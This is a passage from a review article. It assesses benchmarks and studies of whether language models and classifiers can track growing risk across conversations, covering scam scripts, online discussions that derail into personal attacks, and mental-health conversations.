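| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0 | 44.6 | 89.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 55.4 | 34.2 | 61.7 | 20.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 1.7 |

No model ever endorsed the unsafe payment, but this is weak evidence of safety. It was true even of Qwen, which answered "continue" throughout all 240 scams.

A system that answered "verify" to every first message and always blamed the same link would intervene in 100% of scams, diagnose 25% of them correctly and raise a false alarm in every honest conversation. Llama diagnosed fewer scams correctly than this baseline would, and it intervened more often in honest conversations than in scams. GPT-4o diagnosed only nine percentage points more scams correctly than the baseline, though it raised far fewer false alarms. Claude and GPT-4.1-mini clearly used the evidence.

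Claude's timing was also good. At Willow Hall, the decisive evidence comes in the sixth message and the request for documents and a fee in the eighth. All 231 of Claude's interventions came before the request, and nearly all probably came just after the evidence appeared. The messages before the evidence are the same in every version of a family, so a model that intervened before seeing it would do so in the honest versions too, and Claude intervened in only one honest conversation.

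This is close to what risk tracking requires, because the model raised no alarm until there was a reason to. But the danger in these scripts arrives in a single step, so Claude only had to notice one decisive event in the middle of a conversation. That is easier than adding up small concessions such as Lena's payslip, her signature and her old room.

The models had the most trouble with asset control. GPT-4o intervened in 15 of those 60 scams and named the right link in none. Claude intervened in 51 and named the right link in 16, although it got 179 of the other 180 scams right. A wrong diagnosis can be costly even when the warning is justified. Suppose Harris really is Paul Harris but doesn't own the apartment. If a model tells Lena to check his identity, she will check his ID, feel reassured and pay.

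Some of these errors may come from the labels, though. The definition of an authority failure includes lacking authority over the application process, so an employee who handles another team's application could reasonably be said to lack authority. Xu and colleagues list independent annotation as future work, so it isn't clear that people would agree on where one link ends and the next begins. Still, the labels can't explain why GPT-4o advised continuing in 45 of the 60 asset-control scams.

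Models can also name the right link without acting on it. When GPT-4.1-mini read the finished transcripts, it correctly diagnosed 31 of the 60 authority failures but advised continuing in all of them. GPT-4o did the same with 38 of the 60 verification failures. These diagnoses are weak evidence that the models recognized the danger, because GPT-4.1-mini also named a broken link in 52 of 60 honest transcripts, and GPT-4o did so in all 60. They may have filled in that part of the form because it was there, without much confidence in the answer.

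Claude correctly diagnosed 65 of 80 scams (81.3%) under each of the three wordings, so the wording had no overall effect on its diagnoses. Llama intervened in 26 of 80 scams with obvious warning signs but only 14 of 80 with neutral wording. It seems to have responded partly to the deadline, which had nothing to do with whether the conversation was a scam.

### Five chances or one

Three of the models diagnosed more scams when they read the conversation turn by turn than when they read the complete transcript at once, even though the transcript contains all the evidence. Claude scored 81.3% turn by turn and 63.3% on the transcript, GPT-4.1-mini 44.6% and 26.3%, and Llama 11.7% and 4.2%. GPT-4o did better on the transcript, scoring 49.6% compared with 34.2% turn by turn.

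However, the two formats also differ in how many chances the model has to intervene. A live model has up to five, and one intervention is enough. A model that intervened at random 20% of the time would do so at least once in 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 67% of conversations with five chances, but in only 20% of transcripts. This can't be the main reason for Claude's lead, because random interventions would have produced many more false alarms. A live model also sees its previous answers, and each new question draws its attention to the latest message, whereas in the transcript the decisive sentence is one among many. Asking for a fresh judgement at every turn may therefore reduce how much the model has to track on its own.

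The scoring also differs. A live first diagnosis counts only if the model also intervenes, while a transcript diagnosis counts even if the model advises continuing. The diagnosis at the end of the live conversation is a fairer comparison because it counts whether or not the model intervenes. Claude's final diagnosis was right in 79.6% of scams, GPT-4.1-mini's in 41.2%, GPT-4o's in 36.7% and Llama's in 28.7%. The same three models still did better live, so reading turn by turn was evidently not an obstacle in itself.

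### From apartments to job offers

Xu and colleagues also ran a smaller test on job offers, with 80 scams and 20 honest conversations. The links are the same, with a recruiter in place of the landlord's agent and a job in place of the apartment. Most of the models behaved very differently:

| Model | Intervened in scams, housing → jobs (%) | False alarms, housing → jobs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 → 90.0 | 0.0 → 80.0 |
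| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2 → 100.0 | 31.7 → 100.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.0 → 56.2 | 1.7 → 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 55.4 → 95.0 | 20.0 → 70.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3 → 96.2 | 1.7 → 85.0 |

Qwen never intervened in the housing test but intervened almost every time in the job test, so the housing result doesn't show that it can't notice a scam. The models' training data may include many warnings about fake recruiters, leading them to treat a job offer as suspicious from the start. Claude's diagnoses fit this explanation. Its first diagnosis was right in only 33.8% of the job scams and its final one in 70.0%, as one would expect if it often raised an alarm before the decisive evidence appeared and then corrected its reasons.

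The false alarms are probably less serious than they look, because "verify" counts as an intervention. GPT-4o intervened in 14 of the 20 honest conversations without naming a broken link in any of them. Claude intervened in 17 and named a broken link in four. Most of these interventions were probably routine advice to check the recruiter. Lena would have benefited from the same advice before she called the management company.

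An intervention at any point counts against the model for the whole conversation. A model that advises checking at first and says "continue" once the checks succeed gets the same mark as one that never stops warning. The measure therefore gives no credit for lowering an estimate of risk, although tracking risk includes lowering the estimate as well as raising it. When Claude read the finished job conversations, it intervened in only one of the 20 honest ones.

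None of the five models diagnosed any asset-control failure in the job test, live or from the transcript. The problem may be as much with the boundary between the labels as with the models.

### An offer that becomes more persuasive

In *Fraud-R1*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built an earlier test with several rounds. They collected 146 real fraud cases, extracted the scammers' strategies and aims, and had DeepSeek-R1 write 2,141 fraudulent messages in English and Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 then rewrote each message three times, adding credible details, then time pressure, then an emotional appeal, for a total of 8,564 messages.

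The tested model starts with the plainest version. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether the model has recognised the fraud, fallen for it or asked for more details. The model gets the next version only if it asks for details, and it fails if it is still asking after four rounds. The overall success rates of 15 models ranged from 38.9% for GLM-3-turbo to 92.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The role given to the model had a larger effect than most differences between models. As an assistant advising a user, GPT-4o resisted 76.7% of fake job postings. When told to play a person who had received the posting, it resisted 1.3%. Llama-3.1-405B fell from 85.7% to 0.7%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.7% to 73.7%. GPT-4o can't have lost the ability to recognise these scams when the prompt changed. It probably acted as it thought a job seeker would, by applying. The low resistance in this role is a problem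 for anyone who lets a model act on their behalf, but it is poor evidence about what the model can recognise.

*Fraud-R1* also measures tracking less well than its multi-round format suggests. The same offer simply becomes more persuasive each round, so the test mainly measures resistance to pressure. The success rate cannot fall between rounds, because the test ends once a model recognises the fraud. All the messages are fraudulent, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. A model that kept asking sensible questions for four rounds would fail, although Lena would have been safer asking questions than signing a lease.

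### What training adds

In PreScam, encoders trained on the task beat LLMs that had no training on it. Scripted conversations are easy to produce as training data, and several groups have used them to build systems that update their estimate of risk during a conversation. It is often unclear whether these systems learned to follow a scam or only learned patterns specific to one collection of scripts.

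Ghafariasl and colleagues fine-tuned models to rate the risk to an older person after each exchange, and even the best model was off by an average of 1.56 points. On their scale, 5 means "suspicious", 6 "high risk" and 7 or 8 "severe", so an error of that size often changes the meaning of the warning. They tested only fine-tuned versions, so the results don't show how much fine-tuning improved the models. It is also unclear how much memory of the conversation a model needs to match the reference scores. They describe the annotation as covering every cumulative stage, but also say that another LLM labelled each turn independently. If that LLM saw one turn at a time, a model could match its scores by recognising cues in the current turn.

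StreamFraudNet, the system that Vo and colleagues built for phone calls, works on raw audio without a transcript. It cuts the call into two-second pieces and gives each run of five pieces a fraud score between 0 and 1. The first score comes after ten seconds, and a new one follows every two seconds. If ŷ<sub>i</sub> is the score of window i, the estimate for the call so far is

ŷ = Σ γ<sub>i</sub> ŷ<sub>i</sub>, where γ<sub>i</sub> = exp(qŷ<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>r</sub> exp(qŷ<sub>r</sub>)

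and the system learns the number q in training. If q is 0, this is a plain average, so scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.43. If q is 5, the highest score dominates and the result is 0.86. The order of the windows makes no difference in either case. The system can use the order of events within ten seconds, but a call in which the caller makes a threat and then lets the listener verify it would get the same estimate if the windows came in reverse.

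On synthetic calls, StreamFraudNet reached an average AUC of 0.984 after twenty seconds and 0.9953 on the complete call. A similar network that wasn't limited to ten-second windows scored slightly higher at both points, so the main benefit of the windows is that they allow frequent updates. Vo and colleagues trained the system with one label per call, fraudulent or legitimate, and didn't label when the fraud appears, so they can't tell how long after the first sign of fraud a warning comes, or whether a high score in the first ten seconds reflects any fraud at all. This is a real concern because call length alone identified many of the scams. On a larger collection of Mandarin calls, a version trained on that collection was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% for always answering "fraud".

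*SCRIPTMIND* instead takes its scam conversations from 571 real phone calls in which scammers posed as prosecutors. The calls were recorded between 2015 and 2019 and released by the Korean police. The callers followed a script closely. The researchers labelled the purpose of each statement and found 251 transitions from one purpose to another that were significantly more common than expected by chance. The training set has 11,356 fragments of these calls and as many honest examples, in which a police officer summons someone for questioning.

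Training raised the accuracy of EEVE, a Korean model with 10.8 billion parameters, from 0.71 to 0.98. GPT-4o scored 0.90 without that training. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku missed almost no scams, but all three flagged honest calls. Claude's false alarms made up 33% of all test cases, or about two thirds of the honest ones if the test set was half honest like the training set. So training mostly taught EEVE not to flag honest calls, much as a list of scam signs had done for one of the models reading text messages.

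It may also have taught a shortcut. In the examples that *SCRIPTMIND* prints, the honest call is a complete conversation about drunk driving, from "hello" to "goodbye", while the scam is a fragment about a bank account. A model can tell these apart by topic or completeness, without detecting manipulation.

An LLM judge scored how well each model predicted the scammer's next statement and explained his intent. GPT-4o explained the intent about as well as the trained EEVE (0.78 against 0.80) but was much worse at predicting the next statement (0.45 against 0.68). This suggests that the benefit of training comes partly from information about how one group of criminals proceeds, which no reader could work out from the conversation alone.

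### People reading the same way

Because a warning only protects people who believe it, *SCRIPTMIND* tested how warnings affected people's suspicion during a simulated call from a scammer posing as a prosecutor. The 90 participants were split into three equal groups. The first received no warnings, and the second saw a single alert when the caller asked for financial information. The third received the trained model's prediction of the caller's next statement throughout the call, along with a scam warning, the police logo and an alert tone. After each of five stages, participants rated how likely the caller was to be a scammer, from 1 to 7.

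| Stage of the call | Model's predictions | Single alert | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The caller introduces a false case | 5.63 | 5.40 | 5.07 |
| 2. He says the listener is involved | 5.60 | 4.77 | 4.80 |
| 3. He sets up a recorded interview | 4.63 | 3.87 | 4.13 |
| 4. He asks for financial information | 6.27 | 6.00 | 5.23 |
| 5. He announces a summons | 5.73 | 5.63 | 4.43 |

The three groups differed significantly only at stages 4 and 5, and most of that difference was between people who had seen a warning and people who hadn't. The researchers conclude that the predictions protect people better than a single alert, but the two warned groups differed by only 0.27 points at stage 4 and 0.10 at stage 5. The researchers also report that the single alert had no significant effect, but they averaged over all five stages, including the three before the alert appeared. After it appeared,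 the single-alert group was more suspicious than the unwarned group by 0.77 points at stage 4 and 1.20 at stage 5.

The trial also favored the system in other ways. The researchers chose predictions that had turned out to be accurate, and they told all the participants beforehand that the call might be a scam. No participant heard an honest call, so a device that labeled every call a scam might have done just as well.

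The results for unwarned listeners are the most useful part of the trial for judging the models. Their suspicion fell from 5.07 to 4.13 over the first three stages, while the scam was advancing, and rose again when the caller asked about money. They too seem to have reacted more to the demand than to the preparation for it, so an LLM that does the same has a weakness that people seem to share.

Mao, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Making Sense of Scams*, tried to make the preparation visible. They measured how closely two people in a conversation match each other at four levels. For vocabulary, they divided the number of content words that the two messages share by the number that appear in either, and they did the same with grammatical relations. For meaning, they compared numerical representations (embeddings) of the two messages. The fourth score compares a running state for each person,

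S<sub>t</sub> = αS<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − α)e<sub>t</sub>

where e<sub>t</sub> is the embedding of that person's latest message and α sets how much weight the past keeps.

They calculated these scores for 47 real romance scams, using the 40 rounds before the first request involving money. The scores for vocabulary and grammar stayed level, while the two scores for meaning fell over the last ten rounds. In one chat, the scammer begins a long story about his retirement papers and the victim replies only that it all sounds positive. The drop is a plausible sign of trouble that depends on how the conversation develops. But the analysis included no honest conversations, and the meaning scores might also fall whenever someone tells a long story to a polite listener.

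Mao and colleagues then asked 30 people to read ten scams and ten similar honest conversations, one round at a time, and decide which were scams. Each person read some conversations with no help, some with alerts for suspicious keywords, and some with one or both pairs of scores and a short hint about what they might mean. F1 was 0.61 with no help, 0.63 with keyword alerts, about 0.70 with either pair of scores, and 0.82 with all four scores.

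None of these differences in detection was statistically significant, perhaps because each person judged only about four conversations under each condition. The differences in confidence were significant, and with all four scores, readers' confidence began to rise around round 8 instead of round 11 and ended higher. A tool that makes people more confident without demonstrably making them more accurate could do harm, especially if a scammer learns to keep the scores high. The scams also came from the collection in which the researchers had found the pattern, so the hints had an advantage they wouldn't have with scams from other sources.

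The result without hints is a useful human comparison. If each condition had equal numbers of scams and honest conversations, a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.67 imply that readers were right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These conversations differ from those in PreScam and the housing test, so one can't rank people against models. But if attentive readers who know that half the conversations may be fraudulent do this badly, a mediocre score from an LLM doesn't show that it lacks an ability people have.

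### Scripts that can't answer back

In nearly all of these tests, the scammer's lines are fixed. When a model in the housing test answers "verify", the renter doesn't verify anything and the contact carries on as scripted. A real Harris would respond to Lena's questions, perhaps with a forged deed or by taking offence, and his response would be some of the best evidence available. Fixed scripts leave this evidence out and can't show whether the model's advice would have prevented the payment. They also leave out scammers who change tactics when one fails.

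Yuan and colleagues had eight LLMs play scammer and target against each other in 18,648 conversations, so that both sides could adapt. The scam succeeded in about 4% to 5% of conversations, depending on the language. The target explicitly recognised the scam in about a third, and many of the rest reached the ten-turn limit without a result. Yuan and colleagues warn against reading these figures as estimates of real danger. They had to leave out OpenAI's GPT models, which refused to play the scammer, and many conversations broke down because a model's safety rules were triggered.

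Adaptive conversations also make models harder to compare. If one target recognises more scams than another, it may be better at detecting them, or its first reply may have led the scammer into a clumsier approach. Xu and colleagues used fixed scripts, so Claude and GPT-4o received the same words and the difference between them comes from the models. But the 300 conversations were assembled from 20 plans and repeat a lot of phrasing. Claude's behaviour also changed between apartments and jobs, so a good score on one set of scripts is little guarantee of a good score on the next.

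## Forecasting personal attacks in online discussions

Since 2018, researchers have used online arguments to test whether a model can predict that a conversation will turn into personal attacks. The arguments are real and unscripted, and each participant responds to what the other has just said. Half of them stay civil, so a model that always predicted an attack would be right only half the time. An important difference from Lena's case is that a scammer hides where the conversation is going, while people who are getting angry often show it.

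### Two conversations from the same page

The task is called Conversations Gone Awry, after a 2018 paper by Zhang, Chang and colleagues. They took discussions from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors debate what an article should contain. They counted a conversation as derailed only if three crowdworkers all agreed that it ended in a personal attack. A second group then checked that the earlier comments were civil.

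Two of these discussions concern the article on the Dyatlov Pass incident. In one, an editor asks bluntly why the article leaves something out, and the reply is a sarcastic question about adding a bad source just because it exists. In the other, an editor worries that the article relies too heavily on one newspaper, and someone calmly answers that it seems reliable. Only one ended in an attack. On pairs like this, people who saw the opening exchange correctly picked the conversation that ended in an attack 72% of the time.

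Zhang and colleagues paired each derailed conversation with a civil one from the same talk page. Arguments about politics and religion turn nasty more often, so without the pairing a model could score well just by recognising the topic. *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) expanded the Wikipedia collection to 4,188 conversations and also matched the pairs by length. It added 6,842 conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. In that collection, a conversation counts as derailed if moderators removed a comment for being rude or hostile.

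Matching conversations by length reduces the position-only baseline, which beat every untrained LLM in PreScam, to chance accuracy. If the two conversations in a pair are equally long, a system that raises an alarm whenever a conversation reaches its fifth comment will raise one in both or in neither, so it is right about exactly one of them and its accuracy is 50%.

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil also had the system forecast attacks as a conversation unfolds. After every comment, it either raises an alarm or waits, without being told whether or when an attack will come. An alarm at any point before an attack counts as correct, but if the conversation stays civil, a single alarm counts as an error. Early warnings therefore carry no penalty, whereas PreScam's first task counts them as mistakes.

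### Generative models overtake the encoders

*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison. It covers 13 models trained on 60% of an enlarged Reddit collection of 19,578 conversations, with 20% used for the final test. CRAFT is the recurrent network that Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built in 2019. The next three models in the table are encoders, and the last four are generative LLMs with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

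| Model | Accuracy (%) | Attacks foreseen (%) | False alarms in civil conversations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8 | 81.1 | 55.5 |
| BERT-base | 65.3 | 70.1 | 39.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.6 | 73.4 | 36.1 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9 | 73.7 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0 | 73.2 | 33.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.5 | 78.4 | 37.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7 | 76.0 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.0 | 76.1 | 34.2 |

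In this study, all four LLMs beat all eight encoders, the opposite of the ranking in PreScam. The most obvious difference between the studies is that these LLMs learned from the same labelled examples as the encoders. So generative models are not inherently worse at this kind of task, and at least part of the gap in PreScam probably came from a lack of such training.

The evidence for this is limited, because Tran and colleagues didn't test any LLM without training. The LLMs' lead is also small, and they had other advantages. They are many times larger than the encoders and could read up to 8,192 tokens of a conversation, while the encoders saw only the last 512. On the Wikipedia conversations, Gemma 2 still came first with 69.2%, but Mistral (67.8%) scored slightly lower than RoBERTa-large (68.2%).

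### Taking back an alarm

As with the scripted rental and job conversations, the usual scoring gives a system no credit for withdrawing a false alarm. In one Reddit thread that Tran and colleagues include, one user calls another's premise a non sequitur. The second user asks what the first means and explains the point again, and the discussion stays civil. A model might reasonably raise an alarm after the first comment, but it should withdraw the alarm once the tension has passed.

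To measure this, they look at the last forecast before the final comment. If a system raised an alarm earlier but its last forecast is "no attack", it has withdrawn the alarm. The withdrawal is correct if the conversation stays civil and incorrect if it derails. With CR correct withdrawals and IR incorrect ones among N conversations,

Recovery = CR/N − IR/N

Suppose two detectors read the same two conversations:

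| | Derails | Stays civil | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | Alarm, kept | Alarm, kept | 50% | 0 |
| Detector B | Alarm, kept | Alarm, withdrawn | 50% | (1 − 0)/2 = +0.5 |

Both get the first conversation right and the second wrong, so they have the same accuracy, but only B changes its prediction when it should.

Recovery also equals the accuracy a detector would get if only its last forecast counted, minus its usual accuracy, in which any alarm counts. The two accuracies differ only where the detector withdrew an alarm. A correct withdrawal turns a wrong answer under the usual rule into a right one under the last-forecast rule, and an incorrect withdrawal does the opposite. For detector B, recovery is 100% − 50%, which again gives +0.5.

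Gemma 2's Recovery of +1.8 percentage points greatly understates how well it revised its forecasts. The figure is the difference between correct withdrawals (8.4%) and incorrect ones (6.6%). Half the conversations derail, and Gemma 2 raised correct alarms in about 38% of all conversations and false alarms in about 17%, so it had many more correct alarms to withdraw than false ones. It withdrew roughly half of the false alarms and one in six of the correct ones.

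Recovery can't replace accuracy, because a detector gains points by withdrawing false alarms, and one that never raised any could score at most 0. CRAFT had the highest Recovery of the 13 models (+4.9) and the lowest accuracy, and it raised many false alarms that it could later withdraw.

### Reading only the latest comment

Tran and colleagues then gave two of the models only the newest comment at each step and hid everything before it. The last column below shows the accuracy of the last forecast, which is the usual accuracy plus Recovery.

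| Model | Input | Usual accuracy (%) | Recovery (points) | Accuracy of last forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3-large | Whole conversation so far | 68.9 | +1.1 | 70.0 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | Latest comment only | 67.9 | −3.5 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Whole conversation so far | 71.0 | +1.8 | 72.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Latest comment only | 68.7 | −4.7 | 64.0 |

When the models could see only the latest comment, DeBERTa's score fell by just 1.0 point and Gemma 2's by 2.3 on the usual measure. These losses are small mostly because the measure counts an alarm raised at any point in the conversation. If the second comment is hostile, the model raises an alarm, which still counts when the model reaches the fifth comment and can no longer see the second. When only the last forecast counts, the losses grow to 5.6 and 8.8 points.

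A system that can't follow a conversation at all can thus score within about two points of the best model on this benchmark. Good accuracy under an any-alarm rule is weak evidence of risk tracking, including in scam tests that count a warning at any point as a success.

The loss at the last forecast may be somewhat exaggerated. Tran and colleagues describe the models' parameters as unchanged, which could mean that they trained the models on whole conversations and then tested them on single comments. In that case, some of the drop would come from the unfamiliar input. But Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil had already found that context matters. On the original Reddit data, a version of CRAFT built to use only the latest comment was 57.7% accurate, compared with 63.4% for the full version. When they shuffled the comments in both training and testing, CRAFT scored 59.5%, so the order of the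 comments mattered too. On the Wikipedia data, the differences were less than two points.

### Why the threshold had to move

The six best models in Tran and colleagues' study were between 1.3 and 3.6 points less accurate when the alarm threshold was a probability of 0.5, the natural choice, than when it was tuned on separate data. Of the 30 tuned thresholds (five training runs for each model), 28 were above 0.5, and the average was 0.65.

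Tran and colleagues attribute this to how the models are trained. A model is given each conversation only once, cut off just before the final comment. If a civil conversation had a heated moment in the middle, the model's training forecast comes only after things have calmed down. The model is never trained to forecast from the heated moment itself, so it overestimates the risk when it has to do so in the test. This explanation is plausible, but the any-alarm rule would raise the threshold anyway, because every additional forecast is another chance for a false alarm.

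In *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021) trained models on unfinished conversations. With high-quality data, the models gave earlier warnings with a slightly lower F1, but with noisier data, performance dropped sharply. Part of the difficulty may be that every stage of a conversation is labelled with its eventual outcome, so a friendly opening is labelled dangerous if the conversation later derails.

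### When people wait

People raise fewer false alarms on this task than Gemma 2 does. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) had nine students read Reddit conversations one comment at a time and decide after each whether to raise an alarm or see the next. In their second round of ten conversations, the students raised false alarms in 15.6% of the civil ones, compared with 36.2% for Gemma 2 on the same conversations. But they foresaw only 55.6% of the attacks, so their overall accuracy was 70%, about the same as the model's.

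An accuracy of around 70% is therefore not a sign that a model lacks an ability that people have. Many of these conversations could probably have ended with or without a personal attack. The students were 62% accurate in the first round and got feedback after each conversation, so people may also need some practice to do well. But with only 90 judgements per round, the improvement could be due to chance.

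Kim and colleagues used Gemma 2's scores to measure tension and found that the students raised alarms at a lower average score than the model did (0.61 compared with 0.72), so they weren't simply more cautious. But the score fell right after only 24% of the students' alarms, compared with 61% of the model's. The students seem to have recognized which tense moments would pass.

Kim and colleagues tried to give Gemma 2 the same foresight. When its score crosses the threshold, another model writes ten possible next replies, and Gemma 2 scores the conversation again with each one. If more than seven of the ten bring the score back below the threshold, the system holds off on raising an alarm. In a thread about Leonardo DiCaprio's dating life, one user pointedly asks whether another thinks people shouldn't be allowed to call him creepy. Gemma 2's first score would have triggered an alarm, but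 the system held off because nine of the ten simulated replies were calm. The thread stayed civil.

This lowered the false positive rate from 34.3% to 26.7% and left accuracy at 70.9%, but the share of attacks predicted also fell, from 76.1% to 68.4%. Raising the threshold without any simulation could give the same false positive rate while still predicting 66.8% of attacks. Most of the change could therefore be achieved with a higher threshold, and the simulated replies added only 1.6 points of recall. In a scam, waiting could also lose Lena money, because the next message may be the one that gets her to pay.

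### Writing the future in order to predict it

If LLMs are better at writing conversations than at judging them, one could use their fluency to forecast attacks. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, first measured the gap between recognising an attack and foreseeing one. BART, a small language model, classified 95.5% of the Wikipedia conversations correctly with the final comment and 65.4% without it.

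They then trained Mistral 7B to continue conversations. The model generated five continuations of each test conversation, a classifier judged whether each one contained an attack, and the majority judgment became the forecast. With a Mistral classifier, this method reached 71.4%. The same model trained to answer directly reached 64.5%. GPT-4o with four examples in its prompt reached 65.1%, partly because it predicted an attack in 73.6% of conversations when only half contained one.

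The gain of nearly seven points suggests that the model's fluency contains information about the future that its direct answers don't reflect. But the direct Mistral classifier was a weak baseline. Its precision and recall imply that it predicted an attack in about 69% of conversations, so it probably needed a higher threshold. In Tran and colleagues' study, Mistral with a tuned threshold got 68.9% of its last forecasts right on the same Wikipedia collection. Measured against that result, the gain would be only 2.5 points.

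The method also did little for longer-range forecasts. In the main test, the system read everything except the final comment. When it read only the first two comments, generating continuations lowered Mistral's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.5%. When it read the first four, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 62.5%. In their live test, Kim and colleagues found no gain from simply averaging Gemma 2's scores over the simulated replies.

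Scores depend heavily on which civil conversations are used for comparison. On a second collection, made up of short Reddit exchanges that ended either in a personal attack or in a comment that changed the original poster's mind, Mistral scored 90.4% even without continuations. Conversations heading for an attack are much easier to distinguish from ones about to persuade someone than from ones that merely stay polite.

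### Untrained models on GitHub

The best results for LLMs that weren't trained for the task come from GitHub, where programmers discuss software. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) collected 159 threads that turned toxic and 207 that didn't. They prompt a model twice. The model first summarises how the participants are treating each other, including shifts in tone and sources of tension, and leaves out the technical content. It then estimates from the summary alone how likely the thread is to turn toxic.

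With an alarm threshold of 0.3, Qwen2.5-32B misjudged only 30 threads and reached an F1 of 0.901, while Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.852. At a threshold of 0.5, Qwen's F1 dropped to 0.644 because it missed more than half of the toxic threads, although 98.7% of its alarms were correct. Qwen evidently ranked the threads well but gave many of the toxic ones fairly low scores. A researcher who tested only the obvious threshold of 0.5 would have concluded that Qwen was a poor forecaster.

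Imran and colleagues compared the thresholds on the test threads, which biases the best threshold's score upward. However, 0.3 was also Qwen's best threshold on 308 threads from another team's collection, where it gave an F1 of 0.797, compared with about 0.35 for always predicting toxicity.

The task was easier than the one on Reddit or Wikipedia. Imran and colleagues didn't match the threads by length, and they removed 34 in which the toxicity came without warning. The model made its forecast just before the first toxic comment, typically three comments after the discussion had visibly started to go wrong. By then many participants had already expressed bitter frustration or impatience, so the model often had to recognise a quarrel already in progress. Still, removing the instruction to track changes in tone lowered Qwen's F1 from 0.901 to 0.831, which suggests that attention to how the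 thread developed helped. The comparison with CRAFT is less informative, since its best F1 of 0.580 is below the 0.61 that calling every thread toxic would give.

*Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (Yuan, De Kock and Leckie, 2026) also used GitHub to test whether forecasting skill carries over to a new setting. The researchers had an LLM label what each sentence does, such as criticising, disagreeing or complaining. They then trained a model built on RoBERTa-large to predict these labels as well as derailment, so that it would depend less on the vocabulary of one forum. Averaged over several sizes of training set, its AUPR on GitHub was 66.8%, compared with 57.2% for RoBERTa-large alone. When both models were trained only on Wikipedia, they scored 54.2% and 41.6% on GitHub. With the full Reddit training set, RoBERTa-large alone was marginally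 better on Reddit.

These scores average a model's forecasts over the whole conversation. When Yuan and colleagues used the highest forecast instead, as earlier studies had, most of the advantage disappeared, and on GitHub plain RoBERTa-large won 62.1% to 50.8%. The average is less sensitive to a single mistakenly high forecast, but like StreamFraudNet's running estimate for phone calls, it ignores the order of the forecasts.

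## Mental-health conversations in which risk builds gradually

In most of the tests so far, the model reads a conversation between other people. In a mental-health conversation, the person is talking to the model itself, so the model's earlier replies are part of what it has to assess. The model may fail to detect that the person is getting worse, or it may detect this but not change how it responds. The conversation may also gradually influence the model's replies, until it writes things it wouldn't have written at the start.

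### Signs that only matter together

Some statements call for immediate help regardless of what came before. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites an expert group that distinguished acute warning signs, such as a threat of suicide, from broader ones, such as hopelessness, withdrawal and changes in sleep. A model can recognise a threat in one message, much as it can recognise a deadline in a scam. But a bad night, a missed class and a cancelled visit each have an innocent explanation, and a reader has to remember all three to become concerned.

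Professionals can also miss this kind of pattern. Peart and colleagues describe a British government analysis of domestic homicide reviews. In six of the reviews, practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together.

Indirect signs of risk are difficult for models even in a single message. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, tested five LLMs on 2,046 messages. Several responded fairly reliably to explicit disclosures of a crisis, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly. A test of whether models can follow accumulating signs therefore has to keep the signs the same and change only how they are spread across messages.

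### The same five cues, together or apart

Peart and colleagues ran such a test with three experienced mental-health support workers. They wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, each with five cues that should cause concern together but none of which is a crisis alone. All the scenarios use the same 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend. The user either mentions all five cues in the last message or mentions them in passing during the conversation. For each scenario, the support workers decided what a good reply would do, from suggesting support while finishing the task to putting the task aside.

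GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met this standard in 26% to 59% of conversations when the cues appeared together, but in only 3% to 6% when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 met it more often, in 68% to 97% of conversations when the cues appeared together and 59% to 87% when they were spread out.

This is strong evidence that many recent models respond to cues without adding them up. It is also evidence that this is not a general limit of LLMs, since Opus 5 still met the standard in 87% of the conversations with scattered cues.

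Peart and colleagues cite a similar result from Liu and others, who gave three assistants the same messages about suicide risk in three formats. The assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when all the messages were in one prompt, but in only 50.0% when the messages were spread over a five-turn conversation. That was only slightly better than the 41.7% when each message was sent separately, without the earlier ones.

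Neither result shows whether the models failed to detect the pattern or detected it and failed to act on it. Cues that come together are in the message the model has to answer, but when they are spread out, that message may just be a question about dinner. The model may have lost track of the user's lost sleep, or it may have detected it but treated the message as only a request for a recipe, and the reply looks the same either way. Researchers could find out which happened by separately asking the model whether anything in the conversation was worrying.

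### K-Bench

Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *K-Bench*, a benchmark published in September 2026. GPT-4o plays a patient in a conversation of up to 20 turns with the model being tested. Each patient is based on one of 200 profiles, of which 160 involve suicide risk, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or some combination of these, and 40 involve no such risk. The patient reveals any danger gradually, on a schedule that Vowels and colleagues keep secret so that developers can't train on it. They tested 33 models from 14 providers, in 125 configurations with different prompts and reasoning settings.

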